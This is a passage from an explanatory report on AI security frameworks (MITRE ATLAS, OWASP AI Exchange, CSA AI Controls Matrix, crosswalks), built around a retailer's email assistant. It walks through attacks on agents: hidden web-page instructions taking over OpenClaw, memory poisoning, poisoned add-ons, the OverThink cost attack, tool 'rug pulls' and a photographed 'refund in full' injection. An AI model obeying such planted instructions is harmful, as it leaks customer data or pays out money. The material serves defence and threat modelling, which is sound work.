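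Much of the guide's advice probably still applies. A company in 2026 needs a lawyer, a security specialist and someone from the affected department in the discussion for the same reasons as in 2024. It also needs a named executive who can refuse. Roles like these change when a company reorganises, but usually not when a new kind of attack appears.

The guide's advice on escalation is a little more dated. The question of who may overrule whom is the same, but agents leave less time to answer it. A problem with a chatbot that drafts replies can often wait for the next meeting, but an agent that is sending out customers' addresses on a Saturday night has to be stopped right away. The retailer should authorize whoever is on call to switch the assistant off without asking anyone, and promise in writing that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

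Information about threats and tools goes out of date fastest. OWASP renumbered the Top 10 less than a month after the guide came out, and in September 2026 it released an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems. Laws change less often, but a change can affect every system a company has. At level 2 of the maturity framework, companies should already map each use of an agent to regulations such as the EU AI Act.

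The retailer can separate its documents by how often they need to change. It could put roles and powers in a short charter that the board approves and rarely changes. Threats, approved tools and legal requirements could go in a dated annex that the security lead and the lawyer may change without a meeting, with a review every quarter. Otherwise the group will have to reopen the whole charter each time OWASP renumbers a list, and it will probably soon stop keeping the charter up to date.

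## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques

One threat on the retailer's list is that an email tricks the assistant into paying a refund. A developer who has to prevent this needs more detail, such as what the attacker does first, which later steps have to succeed, and where the company could stop the attack. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of such attack steps. Since 2025, MITRE has labelled its techniques by the kind of evidence behind them.

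### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each column of its matrix is a tactic, which is an attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which have sub-techniques. The prompt injection entry, which also appears on MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* page, has direct, indirect and triggered sub-techniques. A user's action or a system event sets off a triggered injection.

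Techniques link to mitigations. Each case study is a step-by-step record of one attack, with the technique for every step.

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts. The two unique to ATLAS are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. The 14 shared tactics no longer match exactly, because ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026) and ATLAS still has one.

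A Microsoft exercise from 2020 shows why ATLAS needs both. According to CyberDefenders, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The team never touched the code, so a catalogue of ordinary break-ins would have barely covered the most important steps.

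ATLAS identifiers also cause less trouble than OWASP's because they don't depend on rank. Prompt injection is AML.T0051 however common it is. When MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, it recorded the change as an update to an existing technique. A retailer that cites an ATLAS identifier in a contract should still add the release number, since MITRE can change the technique's description and mitigations.

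ATLAS catalogues attack techniques, so failures without an attacker don't fit well in it. If the assistant invents a 90-day returns policy, OWASP's entry on misinformation will help the lead more.

### From one attack to a mitigation

In February 2026 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could take over OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices. MITRE (2026) summarised the attack in an investigation of OpenClaw and listed mitigations for many of the techniques it found. This is one way to match the attack's steps to ATLAS entries.

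| What happens | Tactic | Technique | Mitigations in the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a page with hidden instructions that imitate its own control markers, and calls a tool that can run any command | Execution | Indirect prompt injection | Guardrails; restricting tool calls on untrusted data |
| A script plants instructions in the agent's future prompts | Persistence | AI agent context poisoning | Guardrails, logging, memory hardening, separate components, narrower permissions |
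| The attacker sends new commands from a remote server | Command and control | None listed | None listed |

The retailer's lead can substitute a customer's email for the web page in the table. The first row then applies almost unchanged, because the assistant reads text from strangers and can call a refund tool. If tool calls are restricted on untrusted data, the assistant can prepare a refund once an email is in the prompt, but it needs approval to issue it. This is close to Willison and Bista's rule about dropping privileges.

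The second row matters only if the assistant keeps notes from one email to the next. The lead has to look beyond the investigation for the third row, but an ordinary network rule would help, because the assistant's server needs to reach only the mailbox, the order database, the payment system and the model.

MITRE lists guardrails next to tool restrictions without rating either. The lead should prefer the restriction wherever the business can accept it, because it still works when the model follows malicious instructions in an email. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, doesn't help with this choice because its page on prompt injection lists no defences.

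### How much evidence a technique has

MITRE introduced the maturity field with version 5.0.0 in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page defines three levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research or an academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident |

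The maturity field is useful because the catalogue had about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in May 2026, and a lead who spent ten minutes on each would need about 28 hours. The website now has a maturity filter, according to Cunningham and Dotter. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file also records whether a technique applies to predictive AI, generative AI, agents or ordinary company systems, so the retailer can set aside techniques that apply only to predictive models.

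Practitioners still have to consider a technique's maturity together with what the system can do. In the example below, the maturity levels come from MITRE's OpenClaw investigation and the rest is invented.

| Technique | Maturity | The retailer's assistant | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out through an agent's tools | Realized | Can look up any order and email any address | First |
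| Poisoning an agent's memory | Demonstrated | Keeps notes on each customer | Second |
| Compromised third-party AI software | Realized | Has no third-party add-ons | Check before installing any |
| Destroying data through an agent's tools | Demonstrated | Has read-only access to the mailbox and orders | None for now |

A lead who sorted by maturity alone would have ranked add-ons above memory, even though the assistant has memory but no add-ons.

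The levels also don't measure frequency. One incident is enough to make a technique Realized, and it can keep that level even if nobody tries it again. An attack that anyone could copy from a blog post remains Demonstrated until someone reports a real case. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE uses maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but it is a rough one.

For example, PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists prompt injection as Realized, which means that at least one attacker has used it. Few people doubted that, and the label doesn't help explain why OWASP found so few prompt injection incidents.

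A technique can also appear better supported than some of its sub-techniques. MITRE rates the acquisition of public AI artifacts as Realized, but rates one of its sub-techniques, the collection of public datasets, as only Demonstrated. Before paying for a control, a team should check the rating of the specific sub-technique it wants to address.

### From 30 techniques to 101

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in 2021. The figures below for the first two releases come from notes by MITRE (2021) and its *Updates* page. The figures for version 5.1.0 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which credits MITRE's change log.

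| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 (August count) | 57 |

For May 2026, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the data, confirms the count of 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders gives the case studies and the total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques. EC-Council, a security training organisation, gives the number of mitigations.

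EC-Council also says that ATLAS has 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques. The comparable count for November 2025 is 140, so the catalogue grew by 21 per cent in nine months. The figure of 84 techniques for that month excludes sub-techniques, and comparing it with 170 would make the catalogue appear to have doubled.

ATLAS's growth may have slowed after May. EC-Council was still reporting 57 case studies in August, and the data file for version 2026.07 has the same 16 tactics and a modification date of 27 May. MITRE had moved to monthly releases by then, but a monthly release may contain few changes.

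ATLAS techniques increased by about half between version 5.0.0 and May 2026, while mitigations increased by about a third. The slower growth in mitigations isn't necessarily a problem, because one mitigation can work against many techniques. In the OpenClaw investigation, for example, MITRE lists restricting tool calls on untrusted data against five different entries. A small team would benefit from looking for repeated mitigations before reading the techniques one by one.

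CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but its opening example is the Microsoft exercise, in which the attackers worked for Microsoft. The number of case studies therefore can't be read as the number of crimes.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, became very popular after a relaunch in January 2026. It can read messages, browse the web and run commands on its owner's computer without asking each time, so a successful attack can do a lot of damage. Security researchers soon published several attacks, and MITRE investigated four.

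| Date | What researchers showed |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet. A researcher could read passwords for connected services and gain full control inside the agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran. |
| 26 January | A poisoned "skill", or add-on, could run code on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited flaws that made it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. |
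| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off user confirmation and give the attacker control of the computer. |
| 3 February | HiddenLayer's web page planted lasting instructions in the agent. |

MITRE published its report on 9 February, 15 days after the first case and six days after the last. OWASP's new editions take much longer, although a ranked list that needs a vote takes longer to produce than a set of new entries.

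Most of the work was splitting each case into steps. In PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, the first case has ten steps and ten techniques and is labelled "Exercise". MITRE then combined the four cases in one graph to see which techniques they shared. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" because blocking one may stop several attacks. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration.

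This is a sensible way to choose controls, but four cases are a small sample. Researchers picked them, probably because they were striking, and an attacker might prefer a more ordinary technique. The graph is therefore better evidence of how OpenClaw can fail than of which attack is most likely.

MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table lists more than seven and doesn't mark the new ones. Some were older, since MITRE had added memory poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration to ATLAS in September 2025. MITRE also says in the report that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, which seems to contradict "unique". Perhaps it meant that the techniques were new to ATLAS, or that OpenClaw was vulnerable to them in new ways.

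The speed also left three techniques without mitigations, including one of MITRE's own chokepoints. The mitigation column reads only "Still Under Investigation" for malicious links, escape from the agent's container to the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration.

A team with an agent in use would still benefit from the entry. The retailer's lead could read that attackers switch off an agent's safety settings by changing its configuration, and then ask where the assistant's settings are stored. If they are in a file the assistant can edit, a developer can move them somewhere it can't. The fix takes an afternoon, and the team can make it before MITRE finishes its investigation.

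### The companies behind the entries

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, started a project called Secure AI in 2024 to expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter reported on the end of one phase in May 2026. The project had helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 case studies. It had also helped produce the OpenClaw report, the first of a planned series of rapid responses, and made it easier for outsiders to submit entries.

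The post thanks 16 companies. CrowdStrike and Fortinet sell security products, but five of the companies are banks, and others include Siemens, Verizon Business and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. None is a retailer. The banks and companies like Siemens have to defend their own systems, so ATLAS seems to involve more customers of security products than OWASP's project does, judging by OWASP's sponsor list.

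Secure AI also worked on replaying attacks, starting with prompt injections against company chatbots. The scripts for these scenarios let a tester swap one model for another. MITRE planned to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers.

The project also built a knowledge graph, a searchable network of the links between entries, and planned an AI agent that would answer questions using it. MITRE now lists that agent among its public code. The agent could save the lead some of those 28 hours, provided someone checks its answers against the entries.

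Zenity isn't among the 16 companies, but it has had a large influence on ATLAS's coverage of agents. MITRE worked with Zenity to develop new agent techniques for version 5.0.0, which added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents or the data they use. They cover an agent's memory, its configuration, the passwords it can reach and the data it can send out. Zenity says it contributed to five more for the first update of 2026.

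| Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| AI Service API | Hides an attack in normal traffic to an AI service |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent's tools to collect passwords and keys |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Plants harmful content where an agent's tools will find it |
| AI Agent Clickbait | Designs a page that lures a browsing agent into clicking or copying something |
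| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes an agent delete or damage files |

The first came from the case of SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. A company watching for connections to suspicious servers could easily have missed it, because the traffic went to a service that many employees use for ordinary work.

Zenity also says that buyers increasingly ask whether a vendor's product maps its detections to ATLAS. Zenity therefore helps write the categories its customers may use to judge its product. This doesn't make the techniques wrong, and a reader can check SesameOp against the public research. But a coverage claim for ATLAS deserves the same questions as one for the OWASP Top 10.

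### Cisco's criticism

The fullest criticism of ATLAS came from Cisco, which has its own framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and industry guidelines with Cisco's new taxonomy on seven points. It gives Cisco's taxonomy a "Yes" on all seven and none of the others more than one. Cisco could choose points that favored its own taxonomy, but the report's specific objections deserve an answer.

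One objection is that ATLAS has gaps on agents. Chang and colleagues gave it a "No" for "multi-agent/tools" in December 2025. For tools, this was already too harsh, since the techniques MITRE had developed with Zenity were three months old by then, and the 2026 updates made it harsher still. The objection is stronger for groups of agents, because most of the additions concern what an attacker can do to or through one agent, and few concern one agent corrupting another. The retailer can ignore this gap for now because it has only one assistant, but a company whose purchasing agent negotiates with its suppliers' agents has to take it into account.

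They also object that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls or governance, so companies have to combine it with something else. This is correct, even though ATLAS had 32 mitigations by November 2025. One is keeping a human in the loop for an agent's actions, but the retailer's group still had to decide which refunds need approval and who gives it.

ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do, so it isn't the place to look for an approval policy. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that teams assess it for threat modelling and suggests using it alongside a control framework such as Google's SAIF. Cisco's framework has the same limitation at present, since Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their first release doesn't comprehensively map its objectives to controls.

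They also object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. ATLAS does require evidence, but it accepts red-team demonstrations as well as criminal attacks, and its Feasible level includes techniques that have worked only in research. The OpenClaw entries came from researchers, and MITRE published them before it could point to a criminal using those attacks. ATLAS leaves out attacks that someone can imagine but nobody has tried.

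### Waiting for evidence or listing early

Both policies have drawbacks. If MITRE waits for a demonstration, the first victims of a new attack will find nothing about it in the catalogue. The technique used in SesameOp, for example, entered ATLAS only after someone had built the backdoor. Defenders could have predicted on their own that attackers would hide commands in AI traffic, but ATLAS had no entry to suggest it.

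If MITRE listed every plausible attack, the catalogue would be much longer and most entries would have no tested mitigation. Teams would spend time on attacks that may never happen. Vendors could also more easily propose categories that suit their products, because they would not have to cite a documented case.

Categories defined before the evidence exists are also harder to keep stable. Cisco's taxonomy has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, including attacks on sensors and attacks split between text and images. The report uses the code OB-002 for data theft in its body and for jailbreaks in its appendix. Similarly, AITech-1.3 means multi-agent prompt injection in one place and goal manipulation in the other. These inconsistencies look like leftovers from an earlier draft, and Cisco can easily correct them. Still, a retailer that copied a code from the wrong page would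 refer to the wrong category, just as it would if it copied LLM06 from the wrong edition.

The maturity field makes the choice less stark, because MITRE can publish a technique on thin evidence and label it accordingly. This works only if someone keeps the labels current. A technique still labelled Feasible a year after criminals adopt it would mislead teams that filter by maturity, and they would have no way to notice.

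On balance, MITRE's policy of asking for at least a working example seems right for a shared catalogue, because thousands of companies may plan their defences around it and can't each check whether a threat is real. A single company can be more speculative about its own system, because a wrong guess wastes only an hour in a meeting.

The retailer's lead could use the two documents for different parts of the same meeting. Cisco's list includes instructions hidden in images, and the retailer's customers often attach photographs of damaged goods. Someone could write "refund in full" on a card and photograph it next to a broken kettle. The lead can try this on the test system without waiting for a case study. If the assistant follows the instruction on the card, the team has its own demonstration and can submit the result to MITRE.

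## Control catalogues and the mappings between frameworks

An ATLAS entry describes one attack step and a few mitigations. The retailer's lead still needs a full set of controls and a way to show an auditor or a large customer that the company has them. The lead can look up controls by threat in the OWASP AI Exchange, which is edited continuously. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is organized by control and comes out in numbered versions that an auditor can use as a checklist.

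### Prompt injection in the AI Exchange

Readers of the Exchange answer questions about their system to find out which threats apply, then click on a threat to see its controls. The controls for prompt injection are in OWASP's *Input threats*, arranged in seven layers. The middle column gives the retailer's examples.

| Layer | At the retailer | Flaw, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | Choose a model trained to resist manipulation | Models remain easy to mislead |
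| Input and output handling | Strip hidden text and scan emails for instructions | Attackers keep finding ways round it, and detectors make mistakes in both directions |
| Human oversight | An employee approves refunds above £20 | People tire of approving and may lack the context |
| Automated oversight | An alarm sounds at the fiftieth refund in an hour | It reacts only once the trouble has started |
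| User-based least privilege | The assistant sees only the sender's orders | Users often have more rights than the agent needs |
| Intent-based least privilege | It can read mail but not delete it | Nobody always knows the task in advance, so agents get too many rights |
| Just-in-time authorisation | It loses the right to issue refunds while it reads a stranger's email | None given |

OWASP advises readers to assume an injection will get past the first two layers and to use the other five to limit the damage. It also considers limits on privileges far more effective than alarms, which helps a team that can't implement all seven layers choose among them.

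The last layer also has a flaw, at least for this assistant. Every task begins with a stranger's email, so the assistant would never have the right to issue a refund. An employee would have to issue them all, which brings back the third layer's problem of the tired approver.

For agents, OWASP adds the Agentic Rule of Two, a test that takes about a minute. In one session, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An assistant that only drafts replies does the first two. Once it can also issue refunds, it does all three, and a human should supervise it. The retailer's plan to let refunds under £20 through without approval therefore breaks the rule. The company can defend the plan because the payment system caps the loss, but the finance director should know it is an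 exception.

Some controls should be checked with arithmetic before anyone relies on them. OWASP illustrates rate limits with an attack that needs 10,000 attempts, which would take about a week at one a minute. The injection in the red-teaming example, which works 2 per cent of the time, would probably succeed within 150 attempts, or two and a half hours at the same rate. A limit of five emails a day per sender would extend that to a month and inconvenience very few customers, but an attacker with thirty addresses could still make 150 attempts in a day.

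### Prompt injection in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) contained 243 control objectives in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives the current total as 247, still in 18 domains. The Matrix extends the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services, so much of it concerns ordinary matters such as data centres and encryption keys.

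The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate guidance for five roles, and a company has to work out which role it has. The retailer is an application provider because it builds its own assistant on a rented model. If it bought a finished help-desk service instead, it would be an AI customer. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include at least five controls relevant to prompt injection.

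| Control | What it requires | What the retailer might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-09, input validation | Filter or block hostile input | The email filter's update history and red-team reports |
| AIS-10, output validation | Filter or block harmful output | Checks on refund requests as well as on the text of replies |
| AIS-11, agent boundaries | Establish security boundaries for agents | A list of permitted actions, and the payment system's refusal of anything else |
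| AIS-13, sandboxing | Run AI tools and plugins in isolation | An inventory of tools and the results of attempts to break out |
| AIS-15, prompt differentiation | Enable the model to tell user instructions from data and system instructions | Prompt templates that mark where the customer's email begins and ends |

A developer would learn very little from the wording of AIS-11, which is a single short sentence, but the audit steps are much more useful. An auditor should ask which systems the agent can call, what technically stops it from calling others, whether somebody investigates violations, and whether sensitive actions need confirmation. The lead can ask the developers the same questions months before an audit.

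No one can currently meet AIS-15 in full, because instructions and data share one channel. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which attackers adapted their methods to the defences they faced, and got past all eight defences in one study and all twelve in the other. The retailer could mark every email with delimiters and satisfy an auditor on AIS-15, but still pay the refund requested in the white-on-white text.

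The Matrix does offer a route to outside scrutiny, which the Exchange lacks. A provider can answer the Alliance's 320 questions about itself and submit the answers to the STAR registry, or have a third party audit it. The retailer probably doesn't need this for its own assistant, because shoppers won't ask for it, but it should ask its suppliers for it. For the assistant, the lead would do better to design the controls from the Exchange, which openly describes their weaknesses, and then use the audit steps to check that they exist.

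### From a public website to a formal standard

People who never visit the OWASP AI Exchange may still end up following parts of it through standards. According to the Exchange, it has contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard that supports the EU AI Act, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. It also contributes to ISO/IEC 27091, on AI privacy. The material reaches the standards through an official liaison partnership and partly through Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange. He works on both ISO standards and on the European one, for which the EU member states elected him co-editor. The Exchange has also given up copyright in its text, so standards committees can copy it without asking permission.

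The project reported these figures itself, and they count pages submitted. A committee can rewrite or drop whatever it receives, and the Exchange doesn't report how much was kept. In August 2025, OWASP put the contribution to the AI Act standards at 50 pages, so the work evidently continued after that. The Exchange's roadmap for the first half of 2026 included adding the research its authors had done for the European standard to the Exchange itself.

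Formal review is slow because national delegations comment on each draft and the editors have to address their objections. But the published text has held up to criticism and stays the same for years, so a retailer and a supplier can cite a clause in a contract and know that both will read the same words.

Control names in the OWASP AI Exchange can change. The August 2025 snapshot listed a control called PROMPTINPUTVALIDATION. The later page replaces it with PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, which also covers outputs. The new control is better, but a contract that names the old one now refers to a heading that no longer exists. Contracts should cite a dated copy of the PDF that OWASP offers.

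Formal review delays standards. The Exchange notes that ISO standards don't yet cover adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, although researchers have studied it for more than a decade. The Exchange changes much faster. By August 2026 it had already adopted the new code for hidden context exposure, while the main page for OWASP's own Top 10 still presented the previous edition.

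### NIST's control overlays

NIST is trying a third approach, which is to adapt a catalogue that many organisations already use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls produced by tailoring a standard baseline. The baseline comes from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay for agents might keep the existing control on user accounts and add a requirement that an email assistant have its own account.

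A company that already follows SP 800-53 would then have to learn only the differences, and it wouldn't need a crosswalk because the control numbers stay the same. The drawback for the retailer is timing, since NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) schedules all five volumes for completion in 2027. The overview and the volume on predictive AI come first, and the one on agents comes last.

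### How a crosswalk is made

To make a crosswalk, somebody reads an entry in one framework, looks for entries in another that deal with the same thing, and decides how closely they match. OWASP's September 2026 crosswalk maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 combinations to consider. At ten minutes each, that would take more than five weeks of full-time work, not including time to check the result.

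The retailer can use the crosswalk as an index. If it already follows one of the 25 frameworks, the lead can look up prompt injection, find the related controls and check which are already in place. This could save days. OWASP also suggests using the crosswalk to assess gaps in coverage. That takes more care because a link between two entries can mean several things.

A mapping often links one entry to many. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps the SP 800-53 control on account management to eleven controls in the Matrix. A company that manages its accounts well may meet some of the eleven and fail others, and the link doesn't show which. The research organisation RAND links a single control, strict input validation, to at least seven entries in OWASP's lists, including broken authentication. Validating input is sensible, but it won't fix a login page that admits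 unauthorised users.

Entries also overlap only partly. The Exchange says that the logging and monitoring controls in ISO 27002 cover its own monitoring control "fully", but adds that the standard gives no details on the patterns of AI attacks a company should look for. Both statements are defensible, since a company that logs everything has the right control in general terms. But a reader who sees only a tick in a table will miss the second statement, and the retailer could log two hundred unusual refund requests without anyone recognising them as unusual.

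Sometimes people mapping one framework to another have to force a match. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives the example of tool description poisoning, in which an attacker alters the text that tells a model what a tool does. The nearest entry in ATT&CK is supply chain compromise, although the mechanism is entirely different. A defender who follows that mapping will check where the software came from and may never read the tool's description.

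A crosswalk would mislead less if it recorded the strength of each link. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, had a column for this. One copy of its control on filtering input to generative models lists links to eight entries in three frameworks, all with a strength of 0, presumably because nobody had filled in the column. A later copy has no such column. Judging strength is the slowest part of the work, so volunteers probably give it up first.

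### Reading a gap analysis

The Cloud Security Alliance grades how fully the controls in its Matrix match those in other frameworks. Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls have a full counterpart, a partial one or none in each of five other frameworks.

| Framework | Full | Partial | Missing | Bregkou's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
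| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The counts show how much of the Matrix appears in the other document, so a company can't tell from them how much of the AI Act the Matrix would help it meet. The two figures can be very different. If one framework has 100 controls and another has ten, all of which also appear in the first, then the second covers 10 per cent of the first while the first covers 100 per cent of the second, and a salesperson could accurately quote either figure as the overlap.

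The ratings are harder to defend than the counts. AIUC-1 is rated "High" although it lacks 42 per cent of the Matrix's controls. Bregkou explains that 97 of those 104 missing controls are deliberately left to companion standards on general security. Excluding those 97, 47 per cent of the remaining 150 controls have a full counterpart in AIUC-1, 49 per cent a partial one and 5 per cent none, which is a respectable result. But NIST's documents get the lowest rating even though, according to Bregkou, they also leave infrastructure to a companion, SP 800-53. The lead should ignore the ratings and look up the few controls that matter for the assistant, such as AIS-15, which Bregkou finds missing from AIUC-1.

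### Resource abuse, a threat with many entries and few studied defences

Linking a threat in one framework to its counterpart in another does not mean that a defence against it exists. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a review of 120 studies on the security of rented models, 50 of which proposed defences. They sorted the studies by security goal and checked which goals the main frameworks cover. OWASP's Top 10, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance's threat documents all list resource abuse, which the Top 10 calls unbounded consumption, but none of the 50 defences addresses it.

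Many frameworks have an entry for resource abuse, so a crosswalk would make it look like one of the better-covered risks, but the attack is still practical. Zhou and colleagues describe one, OverThink, in which the attacker plants a decoy puzzle in content that the model will read. The model still gives the same answer but reasons for much longer, with slowdowns of up to 46 times on one set of questions. If a reply normally costs the retailer 2p and the cost rose in proportion to the slowdown, a thousand emails containing the decoy would cost £920 instead of £20. Customer service wouldn't notice because the replies would look normal.

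The finding is limited because Zhou and colleagues collected published research, and only five of the 120 studies dealt with availability and cost. A spending cap is too ordinary to need a research paper, so it wouldn't appear among the 50 defences, but the retailer can set one today. The retailer should cap the reasoning on each email as well as the number of emails, since OverThink needs only one message to do its damage. No study in the sample has tested how well such caps work against an attacker who knows about them.

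Zhou and colleagues also found no framework that requires a provider to let customers verify which model answered a request or how many tokens they should pay for. A crosswalk could not reveal this gap, because it only compares frameworks with each other and they all omit the subject. In an earlier audit that they cite, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave output that differed from that of the reference version of the model they offered.

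### Keeping the links up to date

Even a good crosswalk starts to go out of date when either framework changes. On 28 April 2026, MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, which split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Some changes in the release were easy to apply to a crosswalk. MITRE revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems and named a replacement for each, and it publishes a machine-readable changelog, so a script could update those links.

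When a framework splits a category, a person has to update the mapping. If the retailer had linked Defense Evasion to its control on logging, someone would now have to decide whether that control belongs under Stealth or Defense Impairment. Judging by the names, Stealth covers an attacker who blends in with normal traffic, and Defense Impairment covers one who switches the logs off. Alerts on unusual behaviour help with the first, and write-protected logs help with the second. The retailer may find that it has only one of these safeguards, a gap that the old link had hidden.

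MITRE has the same problem on a larger scale. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains mappings between ATT&CK and sets of controls, and ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) announced in February that the center would bring its existing mappings up to version 18 during the year. Version 19 came out about eleven weeks after the announcement. Sundar also planned new mappings to ISO/IEC 27001 and other standards, which will need the same upkeep. An AI-enabled process, also planned, would help with updates. It could save a good deal of time on revoked entries, but for entries that are split, a reviewer would still have to read the old control.

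The amount of work depends heavily on how the frameworks connect. If every framework has its own crosswalk to every other, *n* frameworks need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so eight frameworks need 28. If all eight link to a shared hub instead, they need only eight sets of links. Updates add to the difference. If each of the eight frameworks changes twice a year, and each change affects seven crosswalks, somebody has to do 112 crosswalk reviews a year, compared with 16 reviews for the hub. Linking all 25 frameworks that OWASP covers directly to each other would take 300 crosswalks.

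OpenCRE, another OWASP project, is a hub of this kind. It holds a catalogue of common requirements, and each standard links to them. In August 2025 OWASP said OpenCRE would link AI controls soon. The Exchange now reports that it does, and uses OpenCRE to insert references to other standards into its own pages.

Mapping frameworks through a hub takes less work than mapping them to each other directly, but it is less exact. Suppose the hub's entry for "input validation" links to prompt injection on one side and, on the other, to a web standard that requires parameterised queries. Each link is reasonable, but together they imply that parameterised queries protect against prompt injection, which they don't. Changing the hub's own categories can also break every link at once. A hub is still the better choice for finding related material, but when a control will go into a contract or an audit,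 somebody should compare the two original texts.

Whoever maintains a mapping should record the version of each framework. The certification organisation HITRUST does this in *prompt injection*, where it cites OWASP's 2023 and 2025 lists separately, each with its date. RAND gives the year for entries from OWASP's API risk list but not for those from the LLM list, so its "LLM05" for supply-chain vulnerabilities is correct only if the reader assumes the 2023 list.

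### Another gap, another list

The number of frameworks keeps growing because each one leaves something out. *MCP-38*, from March 2026, is a typical case. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. Shen and colleagues went through the protocol's specification and asked at each point what an attacker could control. They compared the resulting threats with OWASP's two lists and with ATT&CK, and sorted them by whether the older lists covered them fully, partly, or not at all. They then kept only the 38 threats with documented evidence of a successful attack, in a laboratory or in real use.

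Some of the 38 are clearly worth including. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until the customer has approved it and then changes. Shen and colleagues point out that this fits several of OWASP's agentic categories but none of them precisely. It also has a specific remedy, which is to check the tool again whenever its description changes. A developer who looked up only "supply chain" might miss this and check the tool just once.

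Other entries are harder to distinguish from existing ones. MCP-05, excessive permissions, covers tools that request broader access than they need, which is one of the three causes of excessive agency in OWASP's list. A sub-entry in an existing catalogue could have added the protocol details that Shen and colleagues would say the older entry lacks, and practitioners would have had one fewer list to follow.

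Each new list also adds to the mapping work, since a ninth framework creates eight more possible crosswalks. Shen and colleagues did some of this mapping themselves, linking all 38 threats to both OWASP lists and to STRIDE, an older scheme that sorts threats into six types. They used the 2025 edition of the LLM list, which OWASP replaced five months later. OWASP has published a separate two-way crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, and the Cloud Security Alliance maintains its own mapping to AIUC-1. The main OWASP crosswalk has also grown since version 2.0.0, which covered 17 frameworks according to Pkg Stats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*.

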